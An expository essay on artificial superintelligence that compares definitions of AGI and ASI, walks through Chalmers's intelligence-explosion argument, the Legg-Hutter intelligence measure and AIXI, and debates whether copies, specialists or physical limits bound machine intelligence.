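# Artificial superintelligence: what it means, how it differs from general intelligence, and whether machines will learn faster than people

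## What superintelligence means and how it differs from general intelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability on virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a typical person on most of those tasks. A chess program that no human can beat is neither, because it can only play chess. No agreed test exists for AGI or ASI, and some of the disagreement over when they will arrive is about what would count as either.

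### How today's models work

Nearly every system in this debate is a neural network, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Big models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The weights start out random and training adjusts them using data, so engineers do not choose them one by one.

In pretraining, the first stage, a program feeds the model a stretch of text and hides what follows, and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). After "The capital of France is", an untrained model gives "Paris" about the same chance as any other token. The program compares the output with the actual next token and works out which small change to each weight would have made that token more likely. It then makes all the changes together. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, some arithmetic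 and a good deal of programming, since all of these help it predict text.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task many times, such as fixing a faulty program, and a set of tests, a human judge or another model scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Because training depends on these scores, the method works best on verifiable tasks, whose answers can be checked easily and reliably, such as writing a formal proof.

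Inference means running a trained model. The model takes in text, produces one token, adds it to the text and produces the next. Many current models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. This approach, called test-time scaling, uses more computation and often gives better answers. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, so solving a hard problem doesn't change them. But a model is a file, and a company can run it on thousands of machines at once.

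Effective compute is the amount of computation available, adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the calculation, the same data centre can do three times as much work, so counting chips alone understates how much developers have to work with. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, breaks the yearly growth in effective compute into three factors: about 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for better algorithms. Their product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold increase per year. Each factor is uncertain, so the product is even more uncertain.

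### From the ultraintelligent machine to three forms of superintelligence

Accounts of superintelligence usually start with Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

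Good also responded to B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be a bad investment, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. His reply depends on this estimate, but he gave no calculation to support it.

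Good's guesses about how the machine would be built have held up better. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor teaching it much as one would a child. This resembles a neural network trained with reinforcement learning, though Good also imagined the machine's parts communicating by miniature radio.

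The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to make "superintelligence" the standard word. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". These fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. Bostrom left open what the intellect would run on and whether it would be conscious, but he excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but he did not consider them intellects, and they do worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

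Later writers mostly quote the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes it in a collection of definitions: an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom called this definition tentative. It no longer refers to the best human brains, only to "humans", and doesn't specify which ones.

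The book then distinguishes three ways an intellect could be superintelligent. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example, which Milan (2024) reprints in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a simulated human brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Five hours at that rate is equivalent to fifty thousand hours of human thought, or nearly six years without sleep.

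A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Under Bostrom's definition, given in Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, the system's overall performance must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Today's corporations do not qualify, though a company staffed by ten million well-organised copies of a good engineer might. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives examples of tasks that adding people speeds up little or not at all. One person thinking ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Similarly, a large retailer reacts to a shoplifter no faster than the employee at the scene.

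Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom explains the idea by analogy with animals. A chimpanzee could not do contract law even with more time or the help of a million other chimpanzees. In roughly the same way, a quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

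Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so all three could eventually achieve the same things, though they differ in what they can do directly. The distinction still matters for definitions, because an expert that is copied or sped up is superintelligent in number or speed without having any thought that a human expert could not have had.

### Compared with whom, at what, and by how much

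Definitions multiplied as the technology improved. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, remarked that a hundred AI experts would give a hundred related but different definitions of AGI. It proposed a grid that classifies systems by performance, from level 0 (no AI) to level 5, and by generality. A narrow system handles one clearly scoped set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

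| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level | Name if general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI |
| 2 | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Competent AGI |
| 3 | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Expert AGI |
| 4 | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Virtuoso AGI |
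| 5 | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | ASI |

"Levels of AGI" placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1 among general systems as of September 2023 and left every higher general level empty. Those ratings are three years old, which is very old for this field. The levels are still used, though, and Genewein and colleagues define AGI as the level called "Competent AGI".

The grid also shows how two people can agree on everything a given model can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists, because they define the term differently. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGIs because they could talk about almost anything. Morris and colleagues place that usage at level 1. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which Morris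 and colleagues place at level 4.

Much of the difficulty in defining these levels lies in choosing which people to compare machines with. *Levels of AGI* takes its percentiles from adults who have the skill in question, so it measures English writing, for instance, only against people literate and fluent in English. This is a higher standard than the median of all adults. In Hungarian translation, it means matching a typical professional, whereas the median adult cannot do the task at all. Genewein and colleagues describe AGI as "median human-level" on most cognitive tasks and equate this with Competent AGI, which treats the median of all adults as if it were the median of skilled adults.

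Surveys of experts have a similar difficulty. They often use the term *high-level machine intelligence*, which means an AI able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. But a typical human could not do an anaesthetist's job, for example, so the reader has to take the phrase to mean "a typical human in that profession".

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and rejects "human-level" as a definition. It argues that the phrase has no fixed reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks or agreed way to add up abilities. It concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot be the basis of a theory. That seems right, but in practice a rough comparison can still be good enough to distinguish a typical person from the best expert, and the best expert from a research institute.

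Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for ASI at a system that outperforms large collectives of experts on virtually all tasks. They compare it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably outperform them, and would do so perhaps ten times faster or more. Even ten thousand experts would contribute a hundred thousand years of labour over that decade, roughly the output of an entire specialised research field, and an ASI would have to surpass that in about a year.

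The hypothetical experts get only the technology, textbooks and other learning that existed in 2010. Without a fixed date, the standard would rise as better tools made people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI on any task by first building an ASI and then asking it. Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which an AI is an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the result. They set it aside, partly because it could be much harder to meet, since people who work with ever better AI may go on adding something for a long time.

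The report requires an ASI to outperform a company, which Bostrom in 1998 did not count as an intellect. It also allows a single ASI to consist of millions of instances running in parallel, and its high threshold is meant to avoid arguments about where an individual stops and a collective begins.

Definitions also differ in which tasks they include. Most cover only cognitive tasks, but some require physical ones too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen among his proposed tests for AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats such requirements as a reason to abandon the term, because an AI could be a national security concern and still not count as "AGI" if it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. The paper focuses instead on specific dangerous abilities, such as expert virology or fully autonomous AI research, and reserves "superintelligence" for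 systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks.

Even if only cognitive tasks count, someone has to choose which ones. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) divides cognition into ten faculties and holds that a system lagging behind humans in any one of them cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since individual people have gaps too, and they leave the choice of tasks to others. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that a choice between "narrow" and "general" is too crude, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out their alternative, a scale with five levels of breadth.

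Forecasters often need milestones more specific than AGI or ASI, because a predicted date isn't useful if the event is vague. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, uses two that appear in many of the predictions discussed later. The first is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which exists once a company would prefer a research staff made up only of AIs to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is a very high standard, but it covers only one profession. The second is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines as a system that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills.

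Most definitions give the margin over humans only as an adverb. Good wrote "far", Bostrom "greatly", and *Superintelligence Strategy* "vastly". Morris and colleagues require no margin, so an AI that slightly outperforms the best human on most tasks is an ASI on their grid. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to be exact by requiring a superintelligence to beat ensembles of experts in every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin. But statistical significance measures how sure one can be that a gap exists, so even a tiny gap passes with enough trials. The collective bar in *From AGI to ASI* does better here because it expresses the margin in people and years, which a reader can at least imagine.

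Companies and campaigners have used the word in different senses since 2025. That year Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence", an AI that would help each user pursue their own goals. He did not specify in his July 2025 letter what level of ability would count. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a "humanist superintelligence", which he described as very advanced AI that works in the service of people and within limits, with medicine among its first fields. An AI that diagnosed disease better than every doctor but did nothing else would be useful, but it would belong in the narrow column of the DeepMind grid.

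The people who want to stop superintelligence use the stricter sense of the word. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. A company can therefore advertise superintelligence while building something that the statement does not cover.

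### Superhuman and still not superintelligent

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's biology system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold at level 5, above the world's top scientists, and list it as "Superhuman Narrow AI". It cannot write a letter, plan an experiment or explain why protein shapes matter. Genewein and colleagues exclude it from ASI, along with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Predicting protein shapes more accurately would not make AlphaFold an ASI, because its abilities would still be too narrow.

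General models raise a subtler problem because their abilities are so uneven. They can already take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet, which no human can do. Genewein and colleagues report that recent systems have found nearly a thousand security holes in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Recent systems have also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But general models also have large gaps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports one scoring scheme, based on human cognitive abilities, on which GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent, with long-term memory among the serious deficits.

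On the DeepMind grid, a general system's level is set by the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. An imaginary model might beat every human at recall, translation and programming, but sit at the 30th percentile of skilled adults in most other work, such as running a long project or judging what a client really wants. It would not yet be a Competent AGI. If its developers brought those weaker skills up to the 50th percentile, it would become one, while remaining superhuman at recall, translation and programming.

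This is why Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. An AI with only average human ability at everything would have to be worse at arithmetic than a pocket calculator. "Human-level AI" is therefore a misleading name for what the definitions describe, because it suggests average ability at everything. The first system to qualify will match the median person in its weakest important subjects and be better than any human in its strongest. The step from there to ASI may also be uneven, with some fields far past the threshold for superintelligence and others still short of it.

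### An AI that equals the best expert in every field

Whether an AI that only matches the best human specialist in every field is a superintelligence depends on the definition. Such an AI would be as good as the best mathematician at mathematics, the best trial lawyer at advocacy and the best oncologist at treating cancer, but no better, and it would work at human speed.

| Definition | Does this AI qualify? |
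|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No. It equals the cleverest people at their own work and does not far surpass them. |
| Bostrom, 1998 | No. It is not much smarter than the best brains in any field. |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes if "humans" means typical people, no if it means the best ones. |
| Morris and colleagues | No, by a hair. A tie with the best human is not better than all humans, so it is a Virtuoso AGI. |
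| TED-AI | Yes, since matching the best professionals is enough, but this is a milestone and not a definition of ASI. |
| Genewein and colleagues | Not by their main bar, though they would call it "arguably" a form of superintelligence, between AGI and ASI. |
| October 2025 statement | No. It does not significantly outperform all humans. |

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the AI is compared with humans task by task or person by person. Someone in the world can equal it at any given task, but nobody can equal it at all of them, because the mathematician who matches it at mathematics can't match it at surgery. No human has ever been the best in the world at even five unrelated professions. The philosopher David Chalmers used the term "AI+" for an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and this system would comfortably meet that definition if compared person by person.

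The example also assumes a single copy running at human speed, but any owner would run more copies or speed them up. Suppose the owner runs fifty thousand copies, each ten times faster than a person. In one year they do as much expert work as fifty thousand human specialists do in ten, which matches the size and pace of the hypothetical human group that *From AGI to ASI* uses as its threshold. The copies also know everything researchers have learned since 2010, which the humans in that group do not. If the copies coordinate at least as well as the humans would, they plausibly meet the threshold, even though no individual copy is more intelligent than the one in the original example.

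So under the stricter collective definition, the gap between expert-level AI and ASI depends partly on how many chips the owner has and how well the copies work together. More chips might not be enough for Bostrom's quality superintelligence. Fifty thousand fast copies of the best living physicist would make a formidable research institute, but they may all get stuck on the same problems.

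## Whether intelligence can extend far beyond the human level

A much better physicist, if one is possible, might solve a problem that fifty thousand copies of the best living physicist could not. Most people who expect superintelligence believe such a physicist is possible. They see human intelligence as one point on a long scale, with mice some way below and a great deal of room above. The human brain runs on about twenty watts and has to fit through a birth canal, and nobody has given a good reason why the best brain under those constraints should also be the best thinking machine that physics allows.

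### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where the argument fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his name for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

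1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each step also has the condition "absent defeaters", which are disasters, lack of will or deliberate prevention. He deliberately keeps this list short, because the conclusion would be trivially true if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater.

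Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers deny that the brain works like a computer. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could use whatever processes the brain does use. Others, such as John Searle, hold that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour alone, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

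The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether the method that produces the first AI is what Chalmers calls "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it and get a more intelligent result. Human reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain simulation has the same weakness, because a more accurate simulation only matches the original brain more closely. Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. In 2010 Chalmers had to leave open which method would produce the first AI. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so the premise that the method will be extendible is better supported now.

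Chalmers finds it implausible that humans happen to sit at a peak with no easy path to anything higher, because it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently reached an upper limit. The uneven abilities of current models also count against a limit at the human level, since it would have to exist in some subjects and not in others.

Most of the difficulty lies in the step from AI+ to AI++. That step rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence on some agreed measure. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one that designed it, the forty-ninth generation reaches that level. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence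 never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point, no matter how many generations follow.

Chalmers thinks the returns are more likely to grow than to shrink, because small differences in design ability among humans seem to have large effects. His example is that Alan Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. But this is only one example, and Turing differed from the average person in training and interests as well as in intelligence. It makes the thesis plausible for a step or two above the human level, but it is little evidence for the fortieth step.

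Chalmers also concedes that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence, because a measure on which it succeeds can almost always be rescaled so that it fails. He therefore restates it without the word "intelligence". The new version requires only an ability, such as programming, that helps its owner build systems with more of that ability, and a link between it and other things people care about. A link to science is easier to believe than a link to happiness. Chalmers considered motivation the most likely obstacle, since people or their machines might decide not to build more capable systems.

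### A score for intelligence in general

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define a measure of intelligence without reference to humans. They started with a verbal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part of it mathematically. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and both men helped write *From AGI to ASI*.

An agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins over and over, and the agent guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up. It earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Chess, an exam or a job can take the same form. The agent's score is

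Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity, since the shortest program more or less has to contain the whole string.

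There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

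Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, scores very low on this measure. Chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one, so it has little weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in any other. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded scores well above it. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a human would do. They thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is set up to handle human senses.

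In a toy example of the score with only three environments, a specialist gets 0.9 in environment A, 0.2 in B and 0.1 in C, while a generalist gets 0.6 in each.

| Complexity of A, B and C | Weights | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 bits | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.5125 | 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.525 |
| 1, 3 and 4 bits | 0.5, 0.125, 0.0625 | 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.00625 = 0.481 | 0.3 + 0.075 + 0.0375 = 0.413 |

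The generalist wins narrowly in the first row and loses clearly in the second. The agents and environments are the same in both rows, and the only change is that the complexities of B and C are each one bit higher in the second.

That can happen because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many such machines to choose from. If B and C both rely on an operation that is built into one machine but must be written out in full on another, their programs are longer on the second.

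The choice of machine hardly matters for many purposes. One machine can always simulate another by running a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes any complexity by at most a constant number of bits. A hundred extra bits are negligible for a string of a trillion bits. But the Legg-Hutter score uses complexity as an exponent, so a hundred bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

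Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the effect can be extreme when the machine is not simple. They construct an environment in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with none. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. With a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

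They regard their own machines as unnatural. A natural machine might behave well, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define "natural". One could require a machine to have a short translation program to some standard machine, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, someone then has to choose the standard.

### AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score is AIXI, which Hutter defined several years before the score. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and it assigns simpler environments higher probabilities. After each observation, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and results, and takes the action with the highest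 expected reward. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because it already tries something new when what it might learn is worth more than the reward it gives up.

No agent has a higher weighted average score than AIXI across all environments, although an agent built for a single environment can beat it there. AIXI is only guaranteed this result if it and the score use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI whose "dogmatic" reference machine makes it nearly certain that departing from some fixed policy will bring the lowest possible reward forever. It therefore follows the policy unless it already expects almost no reward from doing so, and never finds out that it was wrong. Measured on an ordinary machine, this AIXI can score close to the minimum.

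Nobody can build AIXI, because finding the shortest program that produces something would require knowing which of the shorter programs eventually finish, and no algorithm can determine that in general. The score has the same problem, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computation, but according to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal step in intelligence. The original theory also leaves out any world that contains AIXI, because AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Recent work has extended the theory to cover such worlds.

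Genewein and colleagues place AIXI, an agent with unlimited computation, at the far end of a continuum, with the median human lower down and ASI in between. The theory gives a clear meaning to "more intelligent in general", and nothing in it makes the human level a natural stopping place. It is much weaker as evidence about what people can build, because the mathematics does not show how intelligent a system running in a data centre could become.

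### Many copies of a human-level AI

The argument from copying doesn't depend on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, because it doesn't require any individual machine to be smarter than a person. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than a human. They find it hard to argue that this would not be a step from AGI to ASI.

The number of AI copies that can be run depends mostly on price. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They caution that the trend may not last and that more advanced AIs may each need far more computation.

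Copies would also have organisational advantages. Each would start with everything the original knew, so nobody would have to train it. In a human company, the chief executive can talk to only a few people, so information passes through layers of managers. An AI in that role could in principle talk to every employee.

The copies may lack variety. Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organisations both to many people working in parallel and to people with different specialities doing things together that a uniform group cannot. Copying immediately provides the parallel work, but they write that it is an open research question whether near-identical models also gain from working together.

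There is some evidence that identical AI agents gain less from working together than varied ones do. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compared groups of agents that answered questions by voting or debating. Adding more identical agents helped less and less because their answers were highly correlated. Two agents that differed in both underlying model and assigned persona did better than sixteen identical ones.

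Basic statistics makes this less surprising. If agents estimate a number with the same typical error, averaging two independent estimates halves the variance, the usual measure of error. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging sixteen estimates reduces the variance only to 53 percent of its original value, and adding more agents can never bring it below the 50 percent that two independent agents achieve.

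Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave 25 language models the same open-ended requests, collected fifty answers per request from each model, and picked out the fifty most similar answers to each request. On average, those fifty came from about eight different models. If every model had its own distinct style, they would all have come from one.

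But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. The earlier work had used answers to unrelated questions as its baseline, which makes almost any set of answers look uniform. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison. Changing the prompts reliably made the answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

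The similarity of the copies matters little for work that divides into many separate pieces, such as checking a million lines of code. It matters most where progress needs an idea that none of the copies is inclined to have. An owner can reduce the problem by giving the copies different instructions, training or tools, so the similarity doesn't defeat the copies argument. But it does make a million copies worth less than a million different experts of the same ability, and nobody knows how much less.

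### The case for specialists

Some researchers think the scale of intelligence is itself wrong. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his view that the term means human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment.

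Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues set out the position at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people define generality by what humans can do and then admire humans for being general. Evolution shaped humans to survive in the physical world, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, yet chess turned out to be much easier for computers. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, but an inexpensive program beats him. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are objectively bad at it. People feel general because they don't notice the many things they cannot do at all.

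Hassabis draws the opposite lesson from chess. He finds it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game, along with science and the 747. He also argues that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time, memory or data, and that under real constraints humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

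Both sides have a point, but Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn in principle, while Goldfeder and colleagues are talking about what it can learn in a lifetime.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialised systems outperform general ones. An organism suited to many habitats is rarely the best adapted to any one of them. In machine learning, training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse at each, because the tasks compete for the same weights. AlphaFold became so good at predicting protein shapes because its designers built and trained it for that alone. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either. They add that many large models that look general send each input to a specialised part of the network.

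They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure progress by how quickly it learns a new skill, so researchers do not need an endless checklist of tests. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. To build SAI, they favour models that learn from unlabelled data and build an internal picture of how the world works.

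These arguments don't show that machines will stop near the human level. If Carlsen is bad at chess, it is possible to play much better than he does, and it may also be possible to do much better than the best human chemist or lawyer. SAI is also a very demanding target. A system that could learn to beat humans at every human task, and then did so, would come close to ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it, particularly since their definition allows an ASI to be a large collection of different parts. The remaining disagreement is about design. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a team of specialists to beat one broad model, and if they are right, superintelligence would arrive field by field and might never exist as a single system.

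### The no-free-lunch objection

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under the theorem, no learning or search method does better than any other when results are averaged over all possible problems, with every problem counted equally. For example, if all eight three-digit strings of zeros and ones are equally likely, the digit after 1, 1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Always predicting 1, always predicting 0 and flipping a coin are each right half the time. To do better, a method has to assume something about which problems it will face. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

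Legg and Hutter had already addressed the theorem in 2007. It applies when all environments count equally, but their score gives more weight to simple ones, so a learner that expects simple patterns can do better than others on average. They acknowledged that some broader theorem might limit every agent that a computer could run, but they knew of none.

This reply depends on Occam's razor and on a reference machine, both of which are open to challenge. A weaker reply is enough for the question of superintelligence. The world is full of regularities, or human learning would not work either. A machine needs only to exploit them better than people do, and the theorem gives no reason to think that people already exploit them as well as possible. The argument about energy assumes that each task needs its own share, but much learning is useful for more than one task. Someone who learns algebra,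 for example, can use it in physics, economics and engineering.

Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is likely to face. The no free lunch theorem rules out a machine that is best at everything, but it doesn't limit machines to the human level.

### Limits on any superintelligence

Even an ASI far more intelligent than humans would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues list limits it would face, several of which come from basic physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit. Physics also limits how fast a given amount of matter can compute and how much information a region of space can hold. No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes at least 67 thousandths of a second to reach the far side of the Earth along the surface. To a mind running a thousand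 times faster than a human one, that would feel like more than a minute. A planet-wide superintelligence would therefore have to work as a group of distant parts, with delays in communication between them.

Acting on the world has limits too. Some arrangements of matter are impossible to make with finite space and energy, and building the possible ones takes time and materials. Many experiments also can't run faster than the physical processes they study.

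Intelligence cannot fully make up for missing information. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player wins a note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says "yes" each time, but the stranger has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "yes" in round thirteen. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say "no" and survive. AIXI would have no better way of knowing about the gun than any other player. Measurements also have finite precision, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict a system such as the weather, where tiny differences grow quickly.

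Other limits come from mathematics. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish running, and Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. These limits apply to an ASI as much as to people.

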